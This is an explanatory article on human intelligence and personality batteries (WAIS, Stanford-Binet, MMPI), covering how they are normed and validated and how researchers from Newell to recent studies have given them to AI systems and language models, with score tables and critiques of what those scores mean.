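# Human intelligence and personality test batteries as models for testing artificial systems

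## What the Wechsler, Stanford-Binet and MMPI batteries are, and why they were proposed for machines

A test battery is a fixed set of shorter tests, or subtests, that an examiner gives and scores under one set of rules. Psychologists use batteries to measure traits that they cannot observe directly, such as reasoning ability or proneness to anxiety. Psychometrics is the field that designs these tests and checks whether they work. Three of the best-known batteries are the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), the Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scales and the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). The WAIS and the Stanford-Binet measure mental abilities, while the MMPI measures personality and symptoms of mental disorder.

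The Wechsler, Stanford-Binet and MMPI batteries were all written for people, but researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from intelligence tests since the 1960s. In 1973, one of the founders of the field suggested writing a program that would take a whole battery. Today the system tested is usually a language model, which is trained to produce text. Whether its score means anything depends on how psychologists made the battery.

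### The three batteries

The WAIS is a face-to-face examination of one person, aged 16 to 90, that lasts about an hour. The test-taker explains what two words have in common, repeats strings of digits, copies patterns with coloured blocks and fills in symbols under a time limit. The examiner records the answers, times the speeded tasks and awards points using a scoring guide. The current edition, the WAIS-5, has 20 subtests, which Pearson's *Measure more with WAIS-5* (2025) sorts into five areas: verbal comprehension, visual spatial ability, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), working memory and processing speed. The usual session includes two subtests from each area, and seven of those ten are enough to calculate the overall score, the Full Scale IQ. Clinics, schools, prisons, government bodies and drug researchers use the results. A psychologist can, for instance, compare the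 IQ with a score from the Wechsler Memory Scale, which Pearson normed together with the WAIS-5, to see whether someone's memory has fallen behind their other abilities.

The Stanford-Binet covers a wider age range, from two to past 85, so its kit contains objects to handle as well as books of questions. The fifth edition, which Gale Roid published in 2003, tests fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory, each in a verbal and a nonverbal form. A clinician gives the test to one person at a time, records the responses on a form and scores them by hand or with software. It is used mainly in education. PRO-ED's *SB5 Complete Test Kit with Interpretive Manual and Online Scoring and Report* recommends using the profile of scores to document the strengths and weaknesses of people with learning difficulties, delays and disabilities, as American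 special-education law requires.

A person taking the MMPI-3, the current version of the MMPI, marks 335 statements true or false, which takes 25 to 35 minutes on a computer. The record consists only of those marks and any statements left blank, and there are no correct answers. The answers are scored on 52 scales with names such as Demoralization, Ideas of Persecution and Anger Proneness, and some of the scales check how the person went about answering. The original MMPI used items that separated psychiatric patients from the general population, whatever the items seemed to be about. According to the University of Minnesota's *New Release of World-Standard Psych Test for Today's Population*, psychologists use the MMPI-3 to guide diagnosis and treatment, judge whether patients are ready for a medical procedure, prepare evidence for courts and identify risky candidates for public-safety jobs.

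### What makes the questions a measurement

Most of the expense of a test battery goes into the work around the questions rather than writing them. That work begins with standardised administration, which means that every test-taker gets the same items under the same conditions. *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Manual for Administration, Scoring, and Interpretation* (Ben-Porath and Tellegen, 2020) instructs the examiner to check that the person is fit to be tested, present the items and record the responses only in the standard ways, supervise the session, and keep the room quiet and comfortable. The intelligence batteries add fixed wording for the instructions and rules on when to stop. Without standardised administration, two scores might differ because one examiner gave hints and the other did not.

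The norm sample is the group of people whose scores set a test's scale. Pearson collected the WAIS-5 norms in 2023 and 2024. Its *WAIS-5 by the Numbers* (2025) puts the sample at 2,020 people, whose make-up follows the American census on five demographic variables. The Stanford-Binet sample has 4,800 people. Pearson's *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3* gives the MMPI-3 sample as 1,620, half of them women. The choice of people affects what a score means. EBSCO's *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI)* says the original test's reference group consisted mainly of rural white people with an eighth-grade education who had come to see patients at the University of Minnesota Hospital. A city lawyer's score on that test correctly showed how far she was from rural hospital visitors, but that comparison was not obviously useful.

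A raw score, the plain count of points, means little by itself. To compare it with the norm sample, the scorer subtracts the sample's mean and divides by its standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the mean:

z = (raw score − mean of norm sample) ÷ SD of norm sample

The result, z, is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Each battery then moves z onto a scale without negative numbers:

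- IQ and index scores: 100 + 15z
- Wechsler and Stanford-Binet subtests: 10 + 3z
- MMPI scales, as T-scores: 50 + 10z

Suppose a woman earns 38 points on a subtest, and people her age in the norm sample averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 6. (These numbers are invented because publishers keep the real tables confidential.) Then z = (38 − 30) ÷ 6 = 1.33, and her subtest score is 10 + 3 × 1.33 = 14. The same z corresponds to 120 on the IQ scale and a T-score of 63. If scores follow a normal curve, she did better than about 91 in 100 people her age. If the norm sample had averaged 34 with the same standard deviation, the same answers would give her a z of 0.67, a subtest score of 12 and an IQ equivalent of 110.

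Intelligence batteries compare people with their own age group, so the average IQ stays near 100 at every age. According to the encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Intelligence Testing*, older Stanford-Binet editions had a standard deviation of about 16, so a person two standard deviations above average scored 132 on those editions and would score 130 now. The MMPI-3 applies the T formula directly only to the scales that check how a person answered. For the other scales, Ben-Porath and Tellegen provide "uniform" T-scores, which also adjust the shape of each distribution so that a given T-score represents about the same percentile on every scale.

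Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result for the same test-taker. One way to estimate it is to test people twice, as the MMPI-3's developers did with 275 members of the norm sample, and correlate the two sets of scores. The standard error of a score is the test's standard deviation × √(1 − reliability). For an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.95, a plausible value for a good battery, that is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. An IQ of 120 therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 113 to 127. Stanford-Binet score reports routinely include such intervals.

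A test can consistently measure the wrong thing, so it also needs construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability or trait it is named after. No single number can establish it. Some evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of dimensions underlying many correlated scores. If working memory is a distinct ability, the working-memory subtests should correlate more strongly with one another than with vocabulary. *Construct Validity of the WAIS-5* (2026) applies factor analysis to all 20 subtests. Other evidence comes from outside the test, such as whether people who score high on an anxiety scale also seem anxious to their clinicians.

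All of this evidence comes from people. Psychologists know that Block Design (the subtest with coloured blocks) measures some aspect of spatial reasoning because of how thousands of people did on it and on other tasks. Reliability and validity are therefore properties of scores in a population, and can't be assumed to hold for a different kind of test-taker.

### Newell's single program

The earliest programs for solving intelligence-test items each handled one kind of puzzle. In 1963 Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, which solved geometric problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", and Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky wrote a program that continued series of letters. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, a 2017 survey of about thirty such programs by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, finds that these early researchers mostly wanted to understand how people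 solve the items and what makes an item hard.

Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist who had helped to found AI, made the idea of a program for a whole test battery famous. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, a commentary on the papers of a psychology symposium, Newell (1973) complained that excellent experiments were not producing a unified account of the mind. Psychologists kept posing yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mind has one memory store or two, and testing each one separately. The same person can also do the same task by quite different methods, so a theorist who is free to assume a new method for every task can explain almost any result.

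Newell offered several remedies. Researchers could build complete working models of the mind, or they could take one complex task, such as chess, and explain all of it. They could also keep their many small tasks and build a single system that performs all of them and takes in the instructions for each. He suggested "a standard intelligence test, say the WAIS or the Stanford-Binet" as a ready-made collection of tasks. He acknowledged that Bert Green had called for this in 1964, but thought that only the recent work of Earl Hunt, Nancy Frost and Clifford Lunneborg had made any progress.

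Newell's suggestion takes up only two sentences, though later writers have relied on it heavily. In context, it is a proposal about theories of the human mind. A theorist who has to explain vocabulary, mental arithmetic and block patterns with one mechanism has much less room to improvise than a theorist who can use twenty. Newell doesn't discuss what IQ the program would get, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

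Engineers met the target of the chess remedy by building computers that play better than any human, but psychologists learned little from them about how people play. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, relied on standard search techniques that, as Bringsjord's *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011) concedes, had little cognitive plausibility. The intelligence-test remedy carries the same risk, because a program could score high on the WAIS without showing psychologists much about how people think.

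### Psychometric AI and the robot PERI

Thirty years after Newell's suggestion, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), two researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, used it to define the whole field in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* They answer the complaint that nobody can say what intelligence is by arguing that psychometrics has already made it measurable. They first define an agent as intelligent if and only if it excels at all established, validated intelligence tests. They consider this too narrow, so they define Psychometric AI as the field that builds systems capable of at least solid performance on all validated tests of mental ability. These include tests of mechanical skill and creativity, such as the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, in which people list unusual uses for tin cans.

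ANALOGY didn't start a movement because it could do only the geometric analogies it had been specially prepared for, and critics had pointed out that nobody could explain a new task to it in ordinary language. Bringsjord and Schimanski reply that this criticism applies to narrow tests, and that the WAIS is broad. Its Comprehension subtest consists of conversational questions, such as why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic, and skill at geometric analogies doesn't help a machine answer them.

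They built PERI (Psychometric Experimental Robotic Intelligence) to show that the programme was feasible. PERI had a jointed mechanical arm, a gripper that could be fully open or fully closed, a black-and-white camera, speech software and a large Lisp program to run it all. They chose the Block Design subtest, in which the test-taker uses blocks to reproduce a pattern shown in a picture.

PERI's program stored a description of every block, with the colours and shapes on each side, and took in the target pattern. It first checked whether any single block matched the whole target. If none did, it divided the target into two pieces, then three, and so on, until every piece matched an available block. For each piece in turn, it then found an unused block, turned it to the right angle and had the arm put it in place. Bringsjord and Schimanski report that PERI worked out any configuration in under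 a second of computing time before assembling it.

Real WAIS items could not be published for legal reasons, so the demonstration of PERI used a commercial puzzle of four cubes with 24 different faces, which must be arranged so that all touching edges match in colour. PERI solved the hardest arrangement in seconds, while a clever person might need between several minutes and half an hour. PERI also included programs, built on automated theorem proving, that solved geometric analogies and unseen items from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract patterns.

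PERI was respectable engineering for 2003, but its test results are hard to interpret. Bringsjord and Schimanski report solving times but no scaled score, so PERI can't be compared with the norm sample. The designers had also built the task into the program beforehand, which is the special preparation that critics had complained about. Newell had wanted a system that could follow the test's instructions as well as take the test.

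PERI's next target was Picture Arrangement, in which the test-taker puts jumbled pictures in an order that tells a story. The plan was to pick one picture, search for a logical proof that another could follow it, and repeat. Schimanski's doctoral thesis, *Psychometric AI* (2006), presents results on several problems of this type, along with PERI's earlier success at tasks that involve handling objects. These results don't cover most of the battery. The WAIS has also changed, and Picture Arrangement is not among the 20 subtests of the WAIS-5, so a definition of AI in terms of "established" tests relies on tests that publishers revise every couple of decades.

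Bringsjord and Schimanski answer five objections in the main part of their paper. One is that the Turing test makes Psychometric AI unnecessary. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which, and a machine that could pass might be expected to manage an IQ test as well. Bringsjord and Schimanski reply that separate tests let engineers divide the problem, that the Turing test was far too ambitious to be a useful goal, and that validated tests "look into the heart of mind/brain", so a machine that passes them will be capable of much else.

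The point about dividing the problem holds up well. A profile of subtest scores shows where a system is weak, and a failed Turing test shows only that it failed. The point about ambition has expired: it rested on the observation that no machine in 2000 could converse better than a toddler, and language models have long since gone past that. The point about validity was never sound, and PERI itself is the counterexample. A person who is quick at Block Design tends to do well on the other subtests, and that correlation is what entitles a psychologist to draw wider conclusions from it. PERI was quicker than people at block puzzles and could solve Raven's items, yet it was nowhere near holding the kind of conversation that the Comprehension subtest requires. Besold (2014), in *A Note on Chances and Limitations of Psychometric AI*, makes the general argument: the tests measure performances that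 go along with intelligence in people, so a machine that does well on all of them has shown only that it does well on those performances. He still recommends the tests for tracking progress, because they yield numbers that researchers can compare. That seems right to me as far as it goes, though

 two machines with equal scores may have little in common beyond the scores.

The other objection is that many AI researchers never use psychological tests, so AI can hardly be defined as Psychometric AI. Bringsjord and Schimanski answer that anyone with an ambitious project will break it into modules and build a sub-agent to pass the tests for each one, while a modest project amounts to a small test itself. This answer keeps the definition by counting any check an engineer runs as a test. But such checks lack the norm samples and evidence of construct validity that were the reasons for turning to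 psychometrics.

Using a set of sub-agents, one per test, also gives up Newell's goal of a single program for many tasks, since the set is many programs with a common label. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this the "big switch", in which a small program recognises the type of problem and passes it to a specialised solver. Besold raises the same worry about any finite list of tests. Very few of the thirty or so programs in the 2017 survey attempted more than one kind of test, which suggests that the field was still far from Newell's goal. A language model comes much closer, since it takes instructions in ordinary words and the same system attempts every subtest that can be put into text.

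### Giving the battery, or copying how psychologists built it

Newell, Bringsjord and Schimanski all proposed giving a machine the existing human test, with any score calculated against the human norm sample. The alternative is to develop a new test for machines in the way the WAIS was developed for people: decide which abilities matter, write several tasks for each, fix the conditions, collect a suitable comparison group, and then check reliability and construct validity for the systems being tested.

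Simpson and Twardy made the case for copying the construction in 2008. Their paper, *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, discussed Bringsjord's proposal under the heading "Right idea, wrong test". They liked the breadth of the WAIS and the fact that a pattern of failures is diagnostic, but objected that standard IQ tests cover mainly memory and attention, at which computers excel. Other researchers had already shown that a simple program could get average scores on some IQ tests. The objection is about half right. Ten of the WAIS-5's 20 subtests fall under working memory or processing speed, but the verbal ones require a good deal of language and general knowledge, as Simpson and Twardy acknowledge in a footnote.

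Simpson and Twardy based their own plan on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which describes ten broad human abilities that psychologists identified through decades of factor analysis. In this approach, a good battery has at least two distinct tasks for every broad ability, and each task measures one ability as purely as possible. Simpson and Twardy applied the theory to 23 tasks that other researchers had designed for a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. They labelled each task with the abilities it seemed to need, and concluded that the set should include more tasks on fluid reasoning, reading and writing, quantitative knowledge, processing speed and reaction time.

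They also show how a human task might be adapted for a machine. In the Manikin test, a person sees a vehicle with a figure on either side, sometimes upside down, and decides whether a given figure is on the vehicle's left or right. They suggest shortening the time limit step by step until the system gets half the items wrong, and using that limit as its score. People can take the test in the same form, so their scores can still be compared with the machine's.

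This plan still uses categories of ability derived from people. Short-term memory and vocabulary are separate factors because human scores on them vary partly independently. Nobody has shown that the abilities of artificial systems divide the same way, and a battery that assumes they do may produce a profile of abilities that the system doesn't have. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore want to group tasks using theoretical models of the tasks instead of factor analysis. They also want programs to generate new items, so that a system can't memorize the answers. Difficulty would depend on properties of the problem, such as how many elements a solver must combine.

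Giving a machine the human battery takes little work and produces a familiar kind of score, but it relies on evidence about people that may not apply to the machine. Copying the way the battery was constructed requires gathering such evidence from scratch, and a new battery has no average of 100 until somebody has chosen and tested a comparison group.

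## The Wechsler scale, subtest by subtest, given to language models

To give a machine a human test, a researcher has to turn each item into something the machine can take in and answer. On the Wechsler scale, this is easy for questions about words, harder for pictures, and impossible for coloured blocks if the machine cannot move them. The fullest set of scores for language models comes from the WAIS-IV, the 2008 edition that the WAIS-5 has replaced.

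### The four indices and how their items become prompts

The WAIS-IV has 15 subtests in four areas: verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Each area has an index score, and normally only the ten core subtests count towards these scores. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a study that gave the test to people, lists three core subtests each for verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning, and two each for working memory and processing speed. The other five subtests are supplementary, and an examiner may use one to replace a core subtest that the test-taker can't do.

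Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, most of them at Google, adapted the test for language models in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024). Each prompt contained the manual's instructions, an example and the item. Researchers invent or alter the examples they publish to protect the real test items.

The verbal subtests need the least conversion. In Similarities, the examiner asks how two things, such as a kite and an aeroplane, are alike. Vocabulary is a list of words to define, and Information is a set of general-knowledge questions. The supplementary Comprehension subtest covers everyday reasoning, with questions such as why people bathe. A person answers aloud and a model answers in text, but the examiner can judge both with the same scoring guide.

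Typing the working-memory items changes the task, because the prompt stays available to the model until it has finished answering, whereas a person has to remember what the examiner said. In Digit Span, the examiner reads out a string of digits, and the person repeats it forwards, backwards or in ascending order. The strings grow to eight or nine digits. In the supplementary Letter-Number Sequencing, the person sorts a mixed string, so 2-B-1-N-3-G becomes 1-2-3-B-G-N. Arithmetic consists of word problems. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), an experiment with human participants, reports that in the third edition the examiner presents these problems orally and the person solves them under a time limit without any aids.

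Perceptual reasoning items are mostly pictures, so only multimodal models, which take images as well as text, can attempt them. A Matrix Reasoning item is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker picks the option that completes the pattern. In Visual Puzzles, the test-taker chooses the pieces that fit together to make a design, and may have to turn or flip them mentally. Figure Weights shows a balanced pair of scales with shapes on each side, and the test-taker works out which shapes would balance another pair. In Picture Completion, the test-taker names what is missing from a picture, such as a woman's shadow when the sign next to her casts one. The model received each image with a short written instruction. Most of these items have numbered options, so the answer can be just a few digits.

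Block Design, the remaining perceptual subtest, requires assembling blocks. The robot PERI had an arm for this, but a language model can't handle blocks, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues left the subtest out. They could still calculate the perceptual index because the manual allows Figure Weights to replace Block Design.

The researchers found no such substitute for the processing-speed subtests. In Symbol Search, a person scans a row of symbols and indicates whether it contains a target. In Coding, they copy symbols from a key as fast as they can, and in the supplementary Cancellation they mark every target in a large array. The researchers saw no way to give these tasks that stayed close enough to the manual for the human norms to apply. Typing out the symbols would remove the visual search and the handwriting, which take up most of a person's time, and the model's time would depend mainly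 on the computers running it. The Full Scale IQ requires the processing-speed index, so none of the models in the study has one. A news story that gives a language model's "IQ" on the WAIS-IV must be quoting an index score or an improvised total.

### What the WAIS-5 changed

The WAIS-5 has five indices because its developers split perceptual reasoning into visual spatial ability and fluid reasoning. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, describe the other main changes. The Full Scale IQ needs three fewer subtests than before, the test covers processing speed, working memory and fluid reasoning more broadly, and some new measures require less movement.

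People rank in much the same order on both editions. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports on 186 people who took both, on average four weeks apart. Their two Full Scale IQs correlated at 0.92. Researchers can't calculate this correlation for language models as long as the models have no Full Scale IQ. The measures that require less movement might let a researcher avoid tasks that use blocks or a pencil, but a model's speed would still be hard to compare with a person's.

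### ConceptNet takes a preschool test

In the earliest of the three main attempts to give machines real Wechsler questions, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) tested ConceptNet 4, a database of common-sense facts developed at MIT, rather than a language model. Their paper, *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, compares the system with children aged four to seven on the five verbal subtests of the WPPSI-III, the Wechsler test for young children. They chose a children's test because they expected it to show what AI systems of the time could not do. An average eight-year-old can say why it is bad to put a knife in your mouth, but they knew of no program that could reliably answer such questions.

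ConceptNet stores facts as two concepts joined by one of about twenty relations, as in "a fawn *IsA* deer". A companion program, AnalogySpace, compresses this collection into a smaller table used to score how well a concept and a relation fit together. ConceptNet couldn't process the test questions directly, so the researchers wrote just under 500 lines of code to translate them.

One of their practice questions was why we put on sunscreen in summer. The code identified it as a "why" question, removed that word, reduced the rest to two concepts, "put sunscreen" and "summer", and passed them to AnalogySpace. It then discarded every answer whose relation didn't suit a "why" question and returned the highest-scoring answer that remained, which was that sunscreen is used for "box". When asked why we shower, the system gave the much better answer that showering causes us to "become clean".

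The score depended on both ConceptNet and the code that translated the questions for it, and small choices in that code could change an answer completely. When the code reduced "Why do people shake hands?" to the single concept "shake hand", the answers included "thank" and "meet friend". When it also passed on "shake" and "hand" separately, the top answer was "epileptic fit". The system answered "blue" to almost every question about the colour of something until the researchers wrote a special routine for such questions.

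Ohlsson, a psychologist, marked the answers, since the publisher requires a licensed clinical psychologist or a university researcher in psychology to do this. He scored the test twice, once using only the system's top answer (strict scoring) and once using the best of its top five (relaxed scoring). The scaled scores below use the norms for children aged exactly four, whose average is 10.

| Subtest | Strict | Relaxed |
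|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 13 | 14 |
| Similarities | 13 | 19 |
| Information | 10 | 11 |
| Word Reasoning (guess a word from clues) | 7 | 7 |
| Comprehension | 7 | 7 |

ConceptNet had a verbal IQ of 100, the average for a four-year-old, on the usual combination of Information, Vocabulary and Word Reasoning. But the examiner had to choose an age for ConceptNet, and the same answers gave a verbal IQ of 88 at age five and 72 at age seven. The rules also allow some choice of subtests. Scored as a four-year-old, ConceptNet was at the 21st percentile on its three weakest permitted subtests and at the 79th on its three strongest.

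Even the Comprehension score overstates how well ConceptNet did. It earned only two points on that subtest, which was enough for a score one standard deviation below average because four-year-olds don't earn many either. Its wrong answers were often unlike a child's. When the clues on a practice item described a big yellowish-brown African cat whose males have manes, its first three guesses were "dog", "farm" and "creature".

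The strict Similarities score dropped from 19 to 13, or two standard deviations, when the researchers switched from the 2010 version of ConceptNet to the 2012 version, which had about 5% more concepts. The relaxed score went up. The newer version still had good answers among its top five but more often ranked them below a bad one. Ohlsson and colleagues reject the conclusion that ConceptNet has the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They recommend the test as a way to compare systems and find their weak areas, and the profile of subtest scores supports that use.

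### ChatGPT's verbal IQ of 155

By 2023 testers no longer needed the translation code. Eka Roivainen, a psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, pasted questions from the WAIS-III directly into ChatGPT and described the result in a Scientific American article, *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*. He gave it five of the six verbal subtests (Vocabulary, Similarities, Comprehension, Information and Arithmetic) and estimated its verbal IQ at 155, higher than 99.9% of the 2,450 people in the American norm sample.

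Part of that score reflects how thorough ChatGPT's answers are. In Vocabulary, an answer can earn one point or two depending on how complete it is. In Roivainen's example, defining "gadget" as "a thing like my phone" earns one point, while defining it as a small device or tool for a specific task earns two. ChatGPT's long definitions regularly went beyond what the manual requires, and its answers on Similarities were so thorough that Roivainen began using the stop button to cut them short. He had once taken the test and scored somewhat below 155, which he attributes mainly to his brief answers. A person who knows what a gadget is may not bother to give the longer definition, so the score partly depends on willingness to elaborate.

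The norms also can't support such an exact figure. On a normal curve, about one person in 8,000 scores 155 or more, and the whole norm sample was less than a third of that size. The result shows that ChatGPT answered nearly everything on these subtests correctly, but the norms provide little basis for deciding how far above the best people to place it.

Roivainen left out Digit Span because, he argued, a chatbot lacks the neural circuitry that briefly stores a name or number. A year later, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave models the same subtest, and most got the maximum score. In deciding whether to use the subtest, Roivainen considered the human process it is meant to measure, while the Google-led team considered whether a model could produce the right string.

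Roivainen also asked ChatGPT for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. The answer is Sebastian, but ChatGPT replied that it didn't know which Sebastian he meant. He took such failures as a sign that IQ tests miss some aspects of intelligence. One riddle given to a chatbot in March 2023 is weak evidence for that, but it does show that a chatbot with a verbal IQ score of 155 can fail a question that almost any adult could answer.

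### Ten models take the WAIS-IV

The 2024 study is the broadest of the three. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2023 or 2024. Four took only the verbal and working-memory subtests, and the other six, which were multimodal, also took the picture subtests. One of two trained clinical psychologists scored each answer, and they settled ambiguous cases together. They converted the points using the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

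The table gives the three index scores (average 100) and the four perceptual subtest scores (average 10) for the multimodal models.

| Model | Verbal | Working memory | Perceptual | Matrix Reasoning | Visual Puzzles | Figure Weights | Picture Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
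| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 52 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

GPT-4o scored higher than 99.7% of people in their late twenties on the verbal index, but higher than only 0.3% on the perceptual index. Only about 0.2% of the norm sample had a gap between the two indices as large as those in the table. Claude 3 Opus's zero on Visual Puzzles is odd, since Wechsler subtest scores start at 1, but it doesn't change the overall pattern.

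Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 10th percentile on the perceptual index, much better than the other models. Its index of 81 combines an average score on Figure Weights, a slightly low one on Matrix Reasoning and a very poor one on Visual Puzzles. The index does not include Picture Completion, on which all six models scored 1. The researchers replaced Block Design with Figure Weights. If they had used Picture Completion instead, Claude's three scores would have added up to 11 rather than 20, and its index would probably have been only a little higher than the 58 GPT-4o received for a total of 9. The WAIS-5 would make Claude's uneven performance easier to see, because it reports spatial ability and fluid reasoning separately.

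Claude improved sharply from one generation to the next on two visual reasoning subtests, Matrix Reasoning and Figure Weights. Claude 3 Opus scored 1 on both, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8 and 10. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suggest that models may need a separate, specialised architecture for vision, but acknowledge that this improvement shows ordinary development can produce some visual reasoning. Their data can't settle whether such an architecture is needed, because the companies don't disclose how they built the models.

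The working memory subtests were too easy to separate the top models. All ten models could repeat nine digits forwards, the longest string in the test, as can 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29. Eight could also repeat eight digits backwards, the maximum for that condition, which only 7% of that age group manage. The working memory index goes no higher than 150, so it can't distinguish between the four models that reached that score. Arithmetic accounts for most of the remaining differences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 145 instead of 150 because it scored 17 on Arithmetic, while GPT-4o scored 19.

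Scores varied more on the verbal subtests. All ten models scored 18 or 19 on Information, but none scored above 15 on Similarities. The researchers conclude that models are better at retrieving facts than at reasoning about concepts. That may be right, but Roivainen found that ChatGPT got the highest possible score on the WAIS-III version of Similarities, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same family of models, scored 13 on the WAIS-IV version. The items, prompts and examiners all differed, and any of these might explain the discrepancy.

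Gemini Nano, a small text-only model designed to run on devices such as phones, had the strangest profile. Its verbal index of 89, slightly below the adult average, combines scores of 19 on Information, 4 on Vocabulary and 1 on Similarities, so it describes none of them well. Nano could repeat nine digits forwards but only three backwards, a gap that about 1% of people show, and it got nothing right on Letter-Number Sequencing. These failures are informative because Nano couldn't rearrange information that was in the prompt the whole time.

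### How the changes in procedure affect the scores

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe their procedure as inherently non-standard and list several departures from the manual. The effects don't all go in the same direction:

- The digits, letters and word problems remained in the prompt while the model answered. This raises the working-memory scores, much as letting a person read the digits from a card would. The researchers acknowledge that access to the full text gave the models an advantage on some tests.
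- They removed the warning that the test-taker may ask to hear a problem only one more time. Models tended to respond to such phrases by requesting a repetition instead of answering. Removing it raises scores by preventing wasted answers.
- They left in other spoken phrases, such as "Just say what I say" and "Listen". Some models took these literally and replied that they couldn't hear, or that they were listening. This lowers scores, because the failure has nothing to do with memory or vocabulary.
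- They gave no further instructions after the prompt. A human examiner can clear up a misunderstanding or ask for a fuller answer, so this also lowers scores. The models' habit of giving long answers probably makes up for some of the loss on the verbal subtests.
- The published prompts set no time limit. People have time limits on Arithmetic, and about 20 seconds for each Picture Completion item in the WAIS-III. Removing the limits could raise a slow system's score, but probably made little difference to these models.

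The choice of norms also affects the scores, as it did for ConceptNet, and nobody can say which age group is the correct comparison because a model has no age. People in their late twenties are a more demanding comparison group on some subtests than on others. In the WAIS-5 data that Winter and colleagues analysed, working memory is highest at 25 to 29, visual spatial ability and fluid reasoning are highest at 20 to 24, and verbal comprehension doesn't peak until 45 to 54. If the WAIS-IV follows the same pattern, norms for people in their early fifties would raise the models' perceptual scores and slightly lower their verbal ones.

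The working-memory scores are therefore the least trustworthy of the three, since the largest upward bias applies directly to them. The low perceptual scores are harder to attribute to the testing conditions. The pictures stayed available too, the models had no deadline, and most of the subtests only required them to choose between numbered options. Literal replies to "Listen" don't explain why six models failed Picture Completion, where the instruction was simply to name what was missing. A mismatch between the printed images and the way these models take in pictures may have contributed. Even so, changing the age norms or the wording would not close a gap of 64 to 89 points.

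### Later models

Published Wechsler scores for language models appear to stop with the systems of 2024. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) repeat the 2024 results for the six multimodal models in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, without adding newer ones. On their own benchmark, the AIQ, the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro answered roughly 80% or more of the items correctly in each visual subtest. That percentage can't be converted into a Wechsler score, but it is a good reason not to assume that a perceptual index of 50 describes current models.

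Other researchers have borrowed the Wechsler scale's organisation but written new tasks. In *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying the subtests literally is inappropriate because people and models take in information and act so differently. For instance, a model can reread the whole record of a session at every step, so they define its memory as the ability to keep track of that record and use it. Their KidGym benchmark has 12 game-like tasks that cover execution, perception reasoning, learning, memory and planning. Each task has three difficulty levels and randomly arranged scenes.

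One KidGym task suggests a way around the problem with Block Design. The model sees a picture made of four pieces and has to rebuild it from pieces in a "backpack". It chooses from labelled actions, and the program moves the pieces. The model doesn't need hands, so the task can test whether it understands how the parts form a whole. However, its scores can't be compared with the Wechsler norms, which come from people handling real blocks while being timed.

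Ye and colleagues tested nine families of models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were well ahead of the rest, and the best commercial systems had nearly perfect scores on some tasks. But the models generally had trouble with interpreting abstract images, judging the number of items in a pile and combining several rules. Apart from GPT-4o, which also took the WAIS-IV, these models are newer than those in the 2024 study, though they too have successors. The results suggest that the visual weakness persisted in the newer models.

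Research using other traditional intelligence tests found a similar pattern. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a range of commercial and open-source models did very well on verbal reasoning but struggled with visual and numerical puzzles. The numerical weakness is unexpected given the Wechsler results, since nine of the ten models in the 2024 study scored 15 or more on Arithmetic. However, Wechsler Arithmetic consists of word problems, and a model that can solve those may still fail a number puzzle in another format.

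## The Stanford-Binet: age levels and adaptive difficulty

Many of the Wechsler items were too easy or too hard to distinguish between the language models that took them. The Stanford-Binet grew out of an earlier test that arranged items by difficulty, so that an examiner could find the level at which a child starts to fail. Psychologists later turned this arrangement into a mathematical model, which AI researchers now use to shorten benchmarks (fixed collections of questions for testing AI systems) and to put different systems on one scale.

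### Mental age

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published their first scale in 1905. They wanted to identify children with learning difficulties and, according to EBSCO's *Stanford-Binet test*, to stop adults from mistaking bad behaviour for a lack of ability. Binet also showed how unreliable unaided judgement was. He invited three teachers to his laboratory, where each examined five children they had never met. The teachers made up their own questions, about local canals or the recent death of King Edward, and their estimates hardly agreed. One teacher gave two children different credit for the same answer because she had already decided one was brighter.

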